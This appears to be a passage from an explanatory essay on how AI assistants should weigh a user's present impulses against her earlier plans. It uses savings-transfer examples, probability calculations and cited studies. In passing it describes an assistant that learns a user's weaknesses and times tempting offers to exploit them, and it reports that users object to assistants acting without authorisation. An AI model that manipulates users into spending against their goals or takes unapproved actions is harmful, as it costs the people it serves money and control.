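For an assistant, following the user's priorities matters more than having sensible ones of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two of twelve models shifted their choices as they should have when told to prioritise the future or the present. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first could meet. A small Qwen model chose the later sum about half the time, while leading models respected the deadline in at least 95 percent of cases. The best models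 can therefore take account of a need for cash by a certain date if they are told about it.

### Serving the temptation instead

An assistant that cancels every transfer on request makes the opposite error. It treats Nina's present bias as her preference and helps her act on it. Yang contrasts this deference, which gives too much weight to what a user says now, with giving too much weight to her past.

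Either error can be costly for the same person. Suppose a user has Nina's beta of 0.8 and an emergency one month in five, as in the earlier calculation. On the long-run view, an assistant that always cancels on request costs her about 93 dollars a year in lost savings compared with one that always knows her reasons, and an assistant that never cancels costs her 96 dollars.

The first figure can grow if the assistant learns from her choices. Suppose it concludes that she loves concerts and sends her offers on payday, so that spending the 200 dollars is always worth at least 170 to her. She will then give in twice as often, which will cost her about 186 dollars a year. Companies may have little reason to correct this error, because they profit from it. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) argue that YouTube's recommendations and autoplay lead people to watch more than they intended.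 They cite a study in which people who tried to resist using media reported failing 76 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for smoking and drinking.

### Remedies that do less harm when they are wrong

Showing totals takes little effort and helps people who have misjudged the arithmetic, but the totals have to be relevant to the decision. Omar needs to see that cancelling forfeits 20 dollars but saves him a 60-dollar loan. Totals won't help Nina much, because she hasn't misjudged the numbers.

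Nina and Omar would both choose to save when asked in June and to spend when asked on 1 July, so asking twice would not distinguish them. Asking again in August may help a little, since Omar will probably stand by his decision and Nina may regret hers.

The most informative question the assistant can ask is why the plan changed. Suppose that 90 percent of people with an emergency mention it, and that 20 percent of tempted people invent one. If p was 55 percent beforehand, it falls to about 21 percent when someone reports an emergency and rises to about 91 percent when she doesn't. The assistant can therefore learn more from this one question than from a long questionnaire about money. It still shouldn't treat silence as permission to bind someone to the original plan, because some people with a good reason won't want to explain it to a machine.

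People seem to care a great deal about who decides how much an assistant does on its own. In 88 percent of comparisons between agents whose work was equally good, participants in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) chose the one that respected their preferred level of intervention. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) objected more to unauthorised actions than to wrong answers, and wanted to confirm anything irreversible.

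Commitments that users choose and can leave give them this control, but leaving must be neither too easy nor too hard. Lukoff and colleagues note that people click past weak limits and abandon strict ones. They had 46 people use three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened with recommendations, one with a search box, and one let users switch between the two. The switchable version generally made people feel more satisfied and in control while keeping their viewing in line with their goals. Some gym members accepted contracts for opposite goals, so signing up doesn't prove that a commitment suits someone, and how users can leave matters as much as how they join.

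It might suit both Nina and Omar to agree in advance that a cancellation takes effect the next day. On 30 June, Nina would then value the tickets at 0.8 × 200 = 160 dollars and the savings at 176 dollars, so she would leave the transfer alone. Omar would give notice and have his money a day later. The delay does him almost no harm if the garage can wait, but the agreement needs an exception for emergencies when it can't.
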